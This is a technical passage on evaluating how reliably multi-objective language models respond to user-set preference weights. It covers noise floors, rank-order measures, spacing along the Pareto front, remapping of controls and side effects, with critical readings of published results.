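Two runs at the same weight will not give exactly the same average score, because the model samples its text. Repeating one weight several times gives a *noise floor*, which is how much scores differ when nothing has changed. An eleven-point sweep has ten gaps between neighboring weights, so the evaluator should compare its largest reversal with the largest of ten gaps between repeats, not with a typical gap. Under greedy decoding, the repeats will be identical and the noise floor will appear to be zero, but the result still depends on which prompts the evaluator picked.

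Published differences can be smaller than this noise floor. Vu and colleagues repeated their evaluation with three random seeds. In their five-objective test on Qwen3.5-9B, their method averaged 69.55 and random selection of training labels averaged 69.46, with standard deviations of 0.14 and 0.15, so the gap is too small to distinguish from noise. Repeating only the evaluation also misses variation between training runs. This matters most for MORLHF, where neighboring weights belong to separately trained models and a reversal may come from random variation in training. Measuring the noise floor for MORLHF requires training more than one model at the same weight.

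Using the same prompts at every weight removes much of the noise, because easy and hard prompts then affect every weight's scores alike. Sampling several responses per prompt removes more. For example, suppose a test uses 500 prompts, and scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 between prompts and 1 between responses to the same prompt, while the effect of the weight has a standard deviation of 0.3 between prompts. The difference in mean score between two weights then has a standard error of about 0.11 if each weight has its own 500 prompts, 0.065 if both use the same prompts, and 0.034 if the model also answers each prompt four times at each weight. A true difference of 0.1 would be hard to detect in the first case and fairly clear in the last.

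The simplest way to get an interval is to resample prompts. The evaluator draws 500 prompts with replacement from the original 500, keeps all responses to each drawn prompt together, across all weights, and recomputes the result. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Resampling individual responses would usually make the interval too narrow, because it would treat four answers to one question as independent evidence.

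### What to compare the model with

Training a separate policy for each weight shows how much movement the objectives and the training method allow. In Lee and colleagues' tests, however, MAESTRO matches or beats the separate policies with a single model, so those policies presumably fell short of the best achievable result. Every method should also be tested at the same weights, because a perfect ordering is more likely to occur by chance when there are fewer settings. He and colleagues test MOC at eleven settings but MORLHF at only five. Five settings would fall into perfect order by chance once in 120 tries, and eleven about once in 40 million.

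Results from reimplemented baselines also need careful interpretation. When Lee and colleagues reimplemented MO-ODPO on LLaMA-2-7B, its outputs had little spread, whereas the original work reported a wide spread. The original used a larger model, longer training and full fine-tuning, and Lee and colleagues attribute the narrow spread to their own setting rather than to the method.

Giving the starting model the same instruction shows how much of the change in responses comes from ordinary instruction-following. Lee and colleagues gave their starting model, LLaMA-2-7B, the same prefixes and descriptions of the objectives, and its responses barely changed. A policy trained on one objective pair and tested on the other covered a range four to five times as wide as the starting model's, so it had learned something general about following stated weights. But LLaMA-2-7B dates from 2023, and a newer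 model might respond much more to the instruction alone.

The last comparison is a model that ignores the weights, which can do well on some measures. Lee and colleagues warn about this for their *preference gap*, the difference between the highest and lowest weighted totals over a sweep, where a smaller gap is meant to be better. A model that always scores (1, 1) has a total of 1 at every weight, so its gap is a perfect 0. A model that scores (2, 0), (1.2, 1.2) and (0, 2) as the weight moves from one end to the other has totals of 2, 1.2 and 2. This second model serves every user better but has a worse gap of 0.8.

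An evaluator can imitate a model that ignores the weights by shuffling the weight labels among each prompt's responses and recomputing every measure. This requires no new text. Repeating the shuffle a thousand times shows what values each measure would take if the weights had no effect.

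## Testing whether outputs move in the right order

A sweep produces one score for each weight. If the model responds in the right order, sorting the settings by weight gives the same order as sorting them by score. Even a perfect weighted-sum model can fail this test when the score is a single raw reward, for the reason derived earlier. With two objectives, it is therefore safest to rank the settings by the first reward minus the second.

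### Four measures of order

*Kendall's tau* compares every pair of settings. A pair is concordant if the setting with the higher weight also has the higher score, and reversed if it has the lower score. With n settings and no ties,

tau = (concordant pairs − reversed pairs) / (n(n − 1)/2).

Five weights make 10 pairs. If the scores are in order except for two swapped neighbors, 9 pairs are concordant and 1 is reversed, so tau is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. A perfect order gives 1, a perfectly backward order gives −1, and random orders average 0.

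The *share of reversed pairs* contains the same information as tau but is easier to read. It is 10% in the example, and without ties it equals (1 − tau)/2.

*Spearman's correlation* replaces weights and scores with their ranks and computes an ordinary correlation between the ranks. Without ties it equals 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the gap between a setting's rank by weight and its rank by score. The swapped neighbors each have a gap of 1, which gives 1 − 12/120 = 0.9, whereas tau for the same five scores is 0.8. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that Spearman's correlation is less sensitive to outliers than ordinary correlation and can pick up curved relationships that it misses.

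An *isotonic fit* is the never-decreasing sequence closest to the scores. If two neighboring scores are in the wrong order, the fit replaces both with their average. The residual, given below as a root mean square, measures how far the scores are from the fit. *Faithful-Patchscopes* (2026), a study of how to explain a model's internal representations, reports isotonic regression alongside Spearman's correlation.

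Here are the four measures for some invented sweeps over five weights.

| Scores, from lowest weight to highest | What happens | Tau | Spearman | Reversed pairs | Isotonic residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10, 0.11, 0.12, 0.13, 0.90 | Nearly all the change comes in the last step | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0% | 0 |
| 0.10, 0.50, 0.45, 0.70, 0.90 | One small reversal | 0.8 | 0.9 | 10% | 0.016 |
| 0.10, 0.65, 0.20, 0.70, 0.90 | One large reversal | 0.8 | 0.9 | 10% | 0.142 |
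| 0.30, 0.10, 0.70, 0.50, 0.90 | Two pairs of neighbors swap places | 0.6 | 0.8 | 20% | 0.089 |
| 0.50, 0.10, 0.30, 0.70, 0.90 | The lowest weight gets the third-lowest score | 0.6 | 0.7 | 20% | 0.126 |
| 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | Nothing changes | Undefined | Undefined | 0% | 0 |

Only the isotonic residual distinguishes the small reversal from the large one. It has the same units as the score, so an evaluator can compare it with the residual from repeated runs at a single weight. When one setting is ranked far from its correct position, Spearman's correlation drops more than the number of misordered pairs, which Kendall's tau uses, would suggest.

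de las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning*, recommend Kendall's tau when order is the only expectation, and Spearman's correlation when equal changes in weight should also produce roughly proportional changes in outcome. The second recommendation goes too far. Spearman's correlation takes account of gaps between ranks, not gaps between scores, and it is a perfect 1.0 in the first row even though 96% of the change happens in one step. Equal spacing needs a separate test.

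The last row shows a limitation of the other two measures. A model that ignores its weights and always gives the same answer has no reversed pairs and no isotonic residual, so neither number means much without the range of the scores.

### MOC's perfect score

The most detailed rank-based test of a steerable language model in this literature is probably the one that He and colleagues ran on MOC. They averaged the rewards at each weight setting, which gives one point (r₁, r₂) per setting, and converted each point to an angle:

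s = π/2 − arctan((r₂ + 2) / (r₁ + 2)).

The angle is the direction from a reference point at (−2, −2) to the point given by the average humor and helpfulness scores. Averages of 1 for humor and 0 for helpfulness give an angle of 56°, and swapping them gives 34°. Kendall's tau then measures how closely the order of these angles matches the order of the weights on the first objective. The models were all versions of Llama-2-7B, and the p-values are in parentheses.

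| Method | Weight settings | Tau, humor and helpful | Tau, harmless and helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOC | 11 | 1.00 (5.0 × 10⁻⁸) | 1.00 (5.0 × 10⁻⁸) |
| Rewards-in-Context | 11 | 0.78 (3.3 × 10⁻⁴) | 0.91 (3.0 × 10⁻⁵) |
| MORLHF | 5 | 1.00 (0.017) | 1.00 (0.017) |
| Rewarded Soups | 11 | 1.00 (5.0 × 10⁻⁸) | 0.96 (5.5 × 10⁻⁷) |

MORLHF ties with MOC on both pairs of objectives, and Rewarded Soups ties with it on one, so the results don't support the claim by He et al. that MOC "significantly outperforms all the baselines" on this test. They do support a claim that MOC keeps its order better than Rewards-in-Context.

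MOC and MORLHF both have a perfect order, and MOC's p-value is lower only because it was tested at eleven settings and MORLHF at five. As noted earlier, five settings fall into perfect order by chance far more often than eleven. Counting a perfectly backward order as well, the chance is 2/5! = 0.017 for five settings and 2/11! = 5.0 × 10⁻⁸ for eleven, so MORLHF's p-value is the lowest possible with five settings.

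Rewarded Soups' tau of 0.96 is 53/55, so 1 of its 55 pairs is reversed. A single reversed pair always involves neighboring settings. MORLHF's five weights were 0, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 1, no two of which are neighbors on the eleven-point grid. If He and colleagues had compared all the methods at those five weights, Rewarded Soups would also have scored 1.00. MOC also had one reversed pair (tau = 0.9636) when they retrained it on Qwen2.5-7B. Without repeated training runs, we can't tell how often a pair flips by chance.

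One setting seems to be missing from the Rewards-in-Context result of 0.91, although He and colleagues say that this baseline used the same weights as MOC. Eleven settings without ties cannot give 0.91, but ten settings with 2 reversed pairs give both 0.91 and the reported p-value. The baseline's other result, 0.78, fits eleven settings with 6 reversed pairs.

Tau was more informative when parts of MOC's training on Qwen2.5-7B were removed. Without the penalty for missing the target rewards, tau fell from 0.96 to 0.56, which corresponds to 12 reversed pairs. With the penalty but without reward maximization, it fell to 0.02, about what a random order would give. Differences this large are hard to attribute to a single pair reversed by chance.

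### What the angle leaves out

The angle is a reasonable summary when one reward rises and the other falls at every step, because any sensible measure of balance then gives the same order. It is less reliable when both rewards move in the same direction. Suppose raising the humor weight takes the average (humor, helpfulness) rewards from (1, 1) to (0.5, 0). Both rewards have fallen, but the angle rises from 45° to 51°, so the step counts as correct.

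The result can also depend on the reference point. If the rewards go from (1, 0) to (2, 0.7), the angle falls slightly when measured from (−2, −2) and rises slightly when measured from (−3, −3). The difference between the rewards, which doesn't depend on a reference point, rises from 1 to 1.3.

The angle also doesn't show which objective changed. If humor stays at 1 for every setting while helpfulness falls steadily, tau over the angles is 1.00, even though a user who asks for more humor doesn't get it.

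This is the main reason to compute a rank correlation for each objective separately, as de las Heras Molins and colleagues advise. They tested game-playing agents rather than language models, with three objectives per game and 30 evenly spaced weight vectors. Spearman's correlation between each objective's weight and its return was as follows:

| Game | Objective 1 | Objective 2 | Objective 3 | Average |
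|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tetris | 0.874 (combos) | 0.733 (dropping pieces) | 0.695 (rotating pieces) | 0.77 |
| MOBA, a team battle game | 0.520 (death) | 0.737 (experience) | 0.056 (towers) | 0.44 |
| Snake | −0.160 (food) | −0.655 (corpses) | 0.959 (death) | 0.05 |

The Snake agent responds strongly to two of its weights, once in the right direction and once in the wrong one, so its average makes it look as if it ignores its weights. De las Heras Molins and colleagues suspect a problem with the design of the corpse reward. They may be right, but a negative value doesn't prove a fault, because even an exact optimizer can lower a raw reward when that reward's weight goes up.

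He and colleagues reported a separate tau for each objective when they trained MOC on three objectives. Across eleven weight vectors, MOC's tau was 0.828 for harmlessness, 0.506 for helpfulness and 0.648 for humor, an average of 0.661. Rewards-in-Context got 0.229, 0.343 and 0.428, an average of 0.333. MOC is clearly ahead, but its figures are well below the 1.00 it scored with two objectives.

Part of the drop comes from how the test handles ties. Several of the eleven vectors give an objective the same weight, and SciPy's tau function, which He and colleagues use, corrects for ties by default, dividing by √((P − Tₓ)(P − Tᵧ)). Here P is the number of pairs, and Tₓ and Tᵧ are the numbers of pairs tied on weight and on score. For harmlessness, 5 of the 55 pairs have tied weights, so a model with no reversed pairs and no tied scores would get 50/√(50 × 55) = 0.95, not 1. For humor, such a model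 would get 0.93.

With three objectives, an objective's own weight doesn't determine what its score should be. Suppose the weights for harmlessness, helpfulness and humor are (0.5, 0, 0.5) in one setting and (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) in another. If helpfulness conflicts with harmlessness and humor does not, the first setting may rightly produce more harmless answers, despite its lower harmlessness weight. A fairer test changes one weight while keeping the ratio of the others fixed, as in (0.2, 0.4, 0.4), (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) and (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). As the first weight rises, a model that perfectly maximizes the weighted sum of rewards can never lower the first reward relative to the average of the other two.

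### Results from other methods

Published order scores sometimes use different scales. *Bone Soups* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a variant of Rewarded Soups that trains each specialist on a mixture of rewards before averaging the parameters. The paper reports a "controllability" score for eleven weights on several pairs of objectives. With Llama-2-7B, this variant and MOD score 1.00 on all three pairs. Rewarded Soups scores 0.84 on helpful against harmless and 1.00 on the other two, and Rewards-in-Context scores between 0.80 and 0.85.

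These numbers appear to be the share of pairs in the right order. With eleven settings and no ties, tau can be 0.82 or 0.85 but not 0.84, whereas 46 correct pairs out of 55 is 0.84. A random order averages 0.5 on this scale, compared with 0 for tau, so mediocre results look good. Rewarded Soups' 0.84 would correspond to a tau of 0.67, far below the 0.96 that He and colleagues found for the same method, base model and pair of qualities. The two groups trained their own specialists and may define a correct pair differently, so it is hard to say which figure is more typical.

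Xie and colleagues claim that Bone Soup is more controllable than other methods, but their order scores only partly support this. On long-form question answering with T5-large, an older and smaller model, Bone Soup scored 1.00, 0.98 and 0.93 on three pairs of objectives, while Rewarded Soups scored 1.00, 1.00 and 0.98. Bone Soup's advantage in these tests is the quality of its answers at a given weight, not their order.

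Some work on steerability relies on plots instead. In *MATO*, Luo, Vu and colleagues (2026) steer an existing language model during decoding, without further training, by using prompts that describe each objective. They test humor against helpfulness at six weights in steps of 0.2, plot the average rewards, and judge steerability by how smooth and well spread the points are. But points can be well spread and still be in the wrong order. If the answers for 0.4 and 0.8 were swapped, the plot would show the same points, but tau would fall from 1.00 to 0.60.

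MATO would be a good candidate for a rank test because it changes the user's weights as it writes. At each token, it multiplies an objective's requested weight by exp(−R), where R is that objective's accumulated score so far, and rescales the weights to sum to 1, so an objective that is ahead loses weight. If a user asks for 0.8 humor and humor is ahead by 1.4, its working weight falls to 0.50. If another asks for 0.6 and humor is ahead by only 0.2, the working weight is 0.55. The correction is meant to stop one objective from dominating the other, but it can also bring the working weights for neighboring requests closer together or reverse their order for part of an answer.

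### Why averages flatter a model

All the language-model results above rank averages over many prompts. A user sees one answer to one prompt, and individual answers can follow the right order much less reliably.

Suppose each step of 0.1 in weight raises the mean score by 0.1, and scores for the same prompt and weight have a standard deviation of 1. The difference between two scores then has a standard deviation of √2. The response with the higher weight scores higher with probability Φ(0.1/√2) = 53%, barely better than a coin toss, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Even between weights of 0 and 1, the probability is only 76%.

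With 2,000 responses at each of eleven weights, the average scores fall into perfect order about 99% of the time, and tau is 1.00. If we instead take one response per weight and compute tau for that single sweep, the expected value is 0.22. The weights therefore have a consistent effect on the mean, but a user who moves the slider one step usually can't count on a higher score.

Averages can also hide prompts on which the model reliably moves the wrong way. If each step in weight raises the score by 0.2 on 70% of prompts and lowers it by 0.1 on the other 30%, the mean rises by 0.11 at every step. Tau over the averages is then 1.00, even though the true tau is −1 on those 30% of prompts.

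Evaluators should therefore report whether outputs are in the right order within each prompt, as well as whether their averages are. For a different question, how a response's length relates to its entropy, *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) computes Spearman's correlation and a tie-corrected tau within each prompt, then averages them over prompts. Ranking all responses together would be worse because differences between easy and hard prompts would swamp the effect of the weights.

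Random variation between responses pulls within-prompt tau toward zero. In the example, sampling 16 responses per prompt at each weight and ranking their means would raise the 53% to 61% with no change in the model. A within-prompt tau is therefore hard to interpret without the number of responses behind each score. The probability that a single response at a higher weight outscores one at a lower weight doesn't have this problem, since more samples make the estimate more precise without pushing it up. This probability is worth reporting for neighboring weights and for the two ends of the sweep.

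To find prompts whose outputs really move backward, an evaluator can split the responses in half, use the first half to select prompts with a negative tau, and check whether tau is still negative in the second half. If the reversals were only noise, the selected prompts will have the same mix of positive and negative values in the second half as all the other prompts.

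## Testing whether outputs move by the right amount

A model can order every setting correctly and still give its user very little control. In the invented sweep with scores of 0.10, 0.11, 0.12, 0.13 and 0.90 at five evenly spaced weights, a user could move the slider three-quarters of the way and see almost no change.

### Gain, dead zones, jumps and total range

The *total range* is the difference between the scores at the two ends of the sweep, which is 0.80 in this example. The *gain* is the change in score per unit of weight. It is 0.04 over each of the first three steps (0.01 divided by 0.25) and 3.08 over the last. A *dead zone* is a stretch of weights over which the score changes by no more than the noise floor. A *jump* is a single step that accounts for far more than an equal share of the total range, as the last step does here.

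Any report of these results should give the total range first, because a model can be perfectly proportional without being steerable. For example, its score might rise evenly over the whole sweep, but by only 0.02 in total.

Real models do show dead zones and jumps. In *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?*, Tabach (2026) told Claude Haiku to adjust a resource allocation, using ten words ranging from "slightly" to "drastically". Over 6,620 runs, the ten words produced only five different median outputs. Four of the weaker words gave the same value and the stronger ones jumped to higher levels, yet Spearman's correlation was still 0.845. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) reports that an activation-steering vector meant to make the model more inclined to use tools made it perform worse at intermediate strengths and produced qualitatively different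 behavior at high strengths. Comparing only the lowest and highest strengths would have missed the drop in performance between them.

### An ideal model can respond unevenly

Suppose a prompt has two possible responses with rewards of (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the starting model gives each a probability of one half. The weighted rewards are w and 1 − w, so by the earlier formula for the best model under a KL penalty, the first response has probability

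p(w) = exp(w/β) / [exp(w/β) + exp((1 − w)/β)] = σ((2w − 1)/β).

| Weight on objective 1 | Probability of the first response, β = 0.1 | Probability of the first response, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | below 0.001 | 0.27 |
| 0.2 | 0.002 | 0.35 |
| 0.4 | 0.12 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.88 | 0.55 |
| 0.8 | 0.998 | 0.65 |
| 1 | above 0.999 | 0.73 |

With β = 0.1, 76% of the change in probability happens between weights of 0.4 and 0.6, with little change on either side. With β = 1, the probability rises almost evenly, but its total range is less than half as large. Both models are optimal for their training objective, so the evenness of the response doesn't by itself show whether training succeeded. A model that stopped training early might also show a small, smooth change.

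The gain in this example is 2p(1 − p)/β. It peaks at 1/(2β) when the two responses are equally likely and falls toward zero as either becomes much more likely than the other. The output therefore can't cover the full range and also change evenly with the requested weight. This is less of a problem for prompts with many good intermediate responses, because different compromises can be best at different weights.

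The starting model also affects the weight at which the change happens. If it makes the second response nine times as likely as the first, the two become equally likely at a weight of 0.61 when β = 0.1. When β = 1, the second response stays more likely at every weight, and the first response's probability rises only from 0.04 to 0.23.

An evaluator who knows β and has the training reward models can estimate the ideal curve by sampling many responses from the starting model. At each setting, the evaluator weights each response by exp(weighted reward / β) and averages the scores. This works best when β is fairly large, because at small β a handful of high-reward samples dominate the average.

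Some evaluations reduce the curve to one slope. *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation* (2026) fits a straight line to a judge's scores at slider levels from 1 to 7. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) also uses slopes to summarize activation steering, but only when a straight line fits with an R² of at least 0.90. Slopes make comparisons easy. For example, on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the slope for authority was less than a fifth of the slope for care.

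The R² filter is a sensible precaution but a weak test of proportionality. With β = 0.15, the two-response example has an R² of 0.91 over eleven settings, even though the gain is about 80 times as high in the middle as at the ends. Listing the gain for each step would show this difference.

### Measuring distance along the front

With two objectives, the evaluator can also measure how far the pair of scores moves. Evenly spaced weights usually produce unevenly spaced points on the Pareto front. *Tracing locally Pareto optimal points by numerical integration* (2020) called this a well-known fact. In *SURF*, Jiang and colleagues work out what causes the unevenness.

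Let f(w) be the point on the front that the best model reaches at weight w. *SURF* uses three quantities:

- The traversal speed, v(w) = ‖df/dw‖, is how fast the point moves as the weight changes.
- The arc length, s(w) = ∫₀ʷ v(u) du, is how far the point has traveled since weight 0.
- The normalized curve, Φ(w) = s(w)/s(1), is the same Φ as in the position reading of a weight.

To get N + 1 evenly spaced points, *SURF* inverts the curve and picks the weights wₙ = Φ⁻¹(n/N), for n from 0 to N.

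For a model choosing among a fixed set of responses, the formula that Jiang and colleagues derive for the speed amounts to

v(w) = √(w² + (1 − w)²) × Var(r₁ − r₂) / β,

where the variance is over the model's own responses and each objective includes the KL penalty. The point moves fast when the model is divided between responses that favor different objectives. Once nearly all the probability is on one response, the variance is close to zero and the point hardly moves.

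In the two-response example, the front in raw rewards is a straight line, so Φ is p(w) rescaled to run from 0 to 1. At β = 0.1, the nine intermediate weights must all fall between 0.39 and 0.61 to produce eleven evenly spaced points. At β = 1, evenly spaced weights hardly need to change. The second point, for instance, needs a weight of 0.11 instead of 0.10.

Φ is usually unknown in advance, so *SURF* estimates it during training. It starts with evenly spaced weights, trains briefly at each one, and measures the distances between neighboring points. Adding up these distances gives a rough estimate of Φ, which *SURF* blends with its previous estimate and inverts to get new weights. Training then continues from the existing models. Jiang and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the error in the estimate shrinks to a floor proportional to 1/N². One assumption is that the speed never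 drops to zero, because Φ would be flat across an exact dead zone and have no unique inverse.

Two measures summarize how evenly the points are spaced. The *coefficient of variation* is the standard deviation of the gaps between neighboring points divided by their mean, and the *gap ratio* is the largest gap divided by the smallest. Perfectly even spacing gives a coefficient of variation of 0 and a gap ratio of 1. In the two-response example with eleven evenly spaced weights, raising β from 0.1 to 1 lowers the coefficient of variation from 1.45 to 0.07 and the gap ratio from about 1,300 to about 1.2. The gap ratio depends on only two gaps and becomes very large when the smallest is close to zero.

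Neither measure accounts for the total range, so noise can give a useless control a respectable score. Suppose a model ignores its weights, so its points differ only by random noise of equal size on both objectives. The gaps between points would then have a coefficient of variation of about 0.52 over many settings and somewhat less over a few. An evaluator should therefore compare the size of the gaps with the noise floor before interpreting how even they are.

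### SURF on a language model

Jiang and colleagues tested *SURF* by training Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small model by 2026 standards, to summarize Reddit posts. One reward model scored the quality of the summaries and another scored their faithfulness to the post. They set β = 0.05 and compared *SURF* with separate training runs at six evenly spaced weights. Both methods used the same models at weights 0 and 1, so *SURF* could only move the four weights in between. Each method got 12 rounds of training per weight after a shared warm-up.

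| Measure over 10 batches of 64 prompts | Even weights | SURF |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient of variation | 0.65 ± 0.12 | 0.30 ± 0.17 |
| Gap ratio | 5.89 ± 1.15 | 2.93 ± 5.35 |

The improvement was about the same without the KL penalty in the scores, so the penalty doesn't explain it. But the test prompts came from the training data, and the spread in the table describes variation between batches, not between training runs. It is also hard to tell how much of the spacing is signal. In Lee and colleagues' tests, scorers of summary quality and faithfulness were nearly independent, and the weights had little effect on the summaries. A coefficient of 0.65 is no better than the 0.52 expected from pure noise.

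The spread of the gap ratio is odd. A gap ratio can't be below 1, so ten batches with a mean of 2.93 and a standard deviation of 5.35 would have to include one batch above 16, while the other nine averaged less than 1.5. Such even spacing in nine batches would not fit the coefficients of variation. Jiang and colleagues may have computed the 2.93 from scores pooled over all the batches. They attribute the large spread to the small batches, where a few unusually short or long gaps can change the ratio a lot. The coefficient of variation is more trustworthy than the gap ratio.

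Even spacing also doesn't show whether the points are good trade-offs. Jiang and colleagues ran a second test on Deep Sea Treasure, a grid game in which an agent trades the value of a treasure against the time needed to reach it. Merging the parameters of the two endpoint policies, as Rewarded Soups does, gave almost perfect spacing, with a coefficient of variation of 0.009 and a gap ratio of 1.04, compared with 0.081 and 1.45 for *SURF*. But the merged policies were not on the front, and the reference front was on average about three times as far from their points as from *SURF*'s. Detecting this requires a score for the whole set, such as hypervolume.

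Reporting a spacing measure would still be better than judging plots by eye. Luo and colleagues describe the fronts of MORLHF, RiC and MOD as well distributed, and those of two training-free methods, one of which writes the weights into a prompt, as poorly distributed. A coefficient of variation for each method would have shown how large the difference was.

### Averages that hide switches

All of these measures use averages over prompts, and an average can be proportional when no single prompt is. Suppose a model answers every prompt in full when the harmlessness weight is 0, and another quarter of the prompts switch to refusals at each of four equal steps up to a weight of 1. The share of refusals rises in a straight line from 0% to 100%, so the coefficient of variation is 0 and the gap ratio is 1. Yet a user who tries all five settings on one prompt sees no change at three of the steps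 and a switch from a full answer to a refusal at the other.

An exact optimizer can produce this pattern. Suppose answering a prompt earns a helpfulness reward of a, refusing earns a harmlessness reward of b, and the other rewards are 0. Refusing then has the higher weighted sum once the harmlessness weight passes a/(a + b). With a small β, the optimizer switches sharply from answering to refusing near each prompt's threshold. If the thresholds are evenly spread, the average across prompts is a straight line.

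Repeated sampling can separate this from other ways of reaching the same average. Score an answer 0 for harmlessness and a refusal 1, and consider a weight of 0.5:

| What users get | Average score | Variance between prompts | Variance within a prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the prompts always get an answer, the other half always a refusal | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Every prompt gets a refusal half the time | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
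| Every prompt gets a cautious partial answer that scores 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

Probably only the last row is what most people would expect from a setting in the middle.

An evaluator can find prompts whose outputs switch abruptly during a sweep by computing the share of each prompt's total change that happens in the largest single step. With four steps, this share is 25% if the outputs change evenly and 100% if they switch all at once. Noise inflates the share because the step that measures largest tends to be one that noise has enlarged. Evaluators can remove most of this bias by using half the responses to pick the step and the other half to measure it.

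Switching abruptly between a full answer and a refusal isn't always a fault, because for some prompts these may be the only sensible responses. But if another response scores (0.6, 0.6), it has the highest weighted sum at weights between 0.4 and 0.6, and a model that skips it has missed the best response for those weights.

In activation steering, some prompts also barely respond and others move the wrong way, so an average gain describes neither group. *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026) found that about a quarter of prompts barely moved at ordinary strengths, which means their dead zone covered the whole normal range. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) found that steering pushed between 3% and 50% of samples the wrong way, depending on the dataset.

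### Remapping the control

If the outputs move smoothly and in the right order but at an uneven rate, the easiest fix is to relabel the slider. The evaluator measures the curve from weight to outcome on one set of prompts, inverts it, and checks the result on another set. In the two-response example at β = 0.1, a user who asks to be 25% of the way along would get a weight of 0.445, and the first response would appear 25% of the time.

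Remapping is legitimate if the user's number means a position between the two extremes, because it then delivers what the user asked for. If the number is an exchange rate, remapping breaks a control that was working. For example, a user with a true weight of 0.25 on the first objective values the second response three times as much as the first. The original model almost always gives this user the second response, but after remapping, a quarter of the responses would be the one they like less. The interface should therefore show which meaning applies.

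The model must also respond to smaller differences in weight than it may have been trained on. The nine intermediate settings in the example lie between 0.39 and 0.61, but training in steps of 0.1 covers only 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 in that range. If the model rounds 0.445 to 0.4, the nearest trained weight, it gives the first response 12% of the time instead of 25%. *SURF* avoids this problem by training a model at each weight it picks.

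Relabeling can't extend the total range, because the ends of the slider stay where they were. It can't improve a poor response. It also can't undo a reversal, because a curve that goes up and then down has no single inverse, or fill a true jump, where no weight produces the middle outcome. If each prompt switches at a different weight, one curve for all prompts can only correct the average. *Persona Dosing* (2026), which calibrates requests such as 20, 40, 60 and 80 for traits like sycophancy, states explicitly that it targets the mean over questions and responses, not any individual answer.

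The choice of outcome to calibrate also matters. *Preference-Aware Pareto Steering for Multi-Task Speech LLMs* (Jiang, Sunder and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea behind *SURF* to a model that transcribes speech, timestamps words and translates. The researchers trained a specialist model for each task, then turned each request into target distances from the specialists, measured in training losses, with smaller distances for more important tasks. During training, the method raised a task's weight whenever the model was too far from that task's specialist. Over six requests, the average gap between the requested and achieved shares of distance fell from 0.240 to 0.091.

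The results that users would notice were less orderly. The researchers held the transcription weight at 0.2 and raised the timestamp weight from 0.2 to 0.4 to 0.6, lowering the translation weight by the same amount. Without remapping, the average timestamp error fell from 54.3 to 43.0 to 38.0 milliseconds. With remapping, it was 41.8, 35.2 and 35.8. All three errors were lower with remapping, but they covered a smaller range, and the error rose slightly at the last step. Across the six requests, translation quality varied by 3.35 BLEU points without remapping and by only 1.15 with it. These are single training runs, so the small reversal may be noise. Jiang, Sunder and colleagues say that a larger weight need not improve the corresponding measure. A control calibrated on training losses still needs a separate test on the outcomes users care about.

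For three or more objectives, Jiang, Sattigeri and Chen (2026) replace arc length with surface area in *SURFACE*. Their method estimates how much of the surface each patch of weights covers, then adjusts the weights until the points are spread as requested, either evenly or more densely in some regions. They tested it on standard optimization and reinforcement-learning problems. It can help a developer choose which trade-offs to offer, but it doesn't determine which point on the surface a user means by (0.5, 0.3, 0.2).

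## Measuring unrequested changes in other attributes

When a user moves weight from helpfulness to humor, helpfulness may have to fall. But the user did not ask for longer answers, a ruder tone or more factual errors. Such unrequested changes are called *side effects* or *leakage*. Tests of order and amount miss them because they measure only the objectives that the user traded off.

Even a drop in one of those objectives is necessary only if no available response delivers the requested gain without it. In *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, Tsoi and Dönmez (2026) paired helpfulness with several other qualities and trained models with MODPO, a 2024 method that produces a separate model for each weight. On HelpSteer, a dataset with human ratings, their Llama-2-7B models beat the starting model on both helpfulness and correctness at every weight. Helpfulness and concision did trade off, and no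 weight improved both. This difference was visible in the human ratings before any training. Helpfulness and concision favored different responses in 77% of the rated pairs, compared with 3% for helpfulness and correctness.

Another way to test whether a loss is required is to ask for the lost quality as well. Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026) did this with style prompts in *A Concise Agent is Less Expert*. A language model compared each styled answer with a neutral one. The win rate is how often it judged the styled answer to have more of a given quality, so 50% means no effect.

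| Prompt | Model | Win rate on the requested style | Win rate on the other quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Concise" | Llama-3-8B | 81% (concise) | 28% (expert) |
| "Concise and expert" | Llama-3-8B | 48% (concise) | 71% (expert) |
| "Polite" | Qwen3-8B | 70% (polite) | 44% (efficient) |
| "Polite and efficient" | Qwen3-8B | 98% (polite) | 64% (efficient) |

Asking for expertise eliminated the gain in concision, which suggests that at least part of the loss of expertise was required for concision. Asking for efficiency also made the answers more polite, so the original loss of efficiency was an avoidable side effect. A failed attempt to restore an attribute is weaker evidence than a successful one, because a better prompt or model might still produce an answer that is both concise and expert.

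### A response matrix

To find side effects, an evaluator needs a table showing how changes in the weights affect every measured attribute, including attributes that aren't objectives. Each row of this *response matrix* is a change in the weights, and each column is an attribute. With three or more objectives, each row can represent raising one weight while keeping the others in a fixed ratio, as in the test of order. With two objectives, the matrix has only one row, because raising one weight is the same as lowering the other.

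The matrix should also record how much the model differs from its starting model. The example below shows one row, with its attributes listed vertically. The numbers are invented.

| Attribute | Starting model | Humor weight 0 | Humor weight 0.5 | Humor weight 1 | Change over the sweep | Average change from the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humor score | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | +0.6 | +0.3 |
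| Helpfulness score | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | −0.2 | +0.2 |
| Words per answer | 120 | 240 | 240 | 240 | 0 | +120 |
| Factual errors per answer | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | +0.2 | +0.1 |

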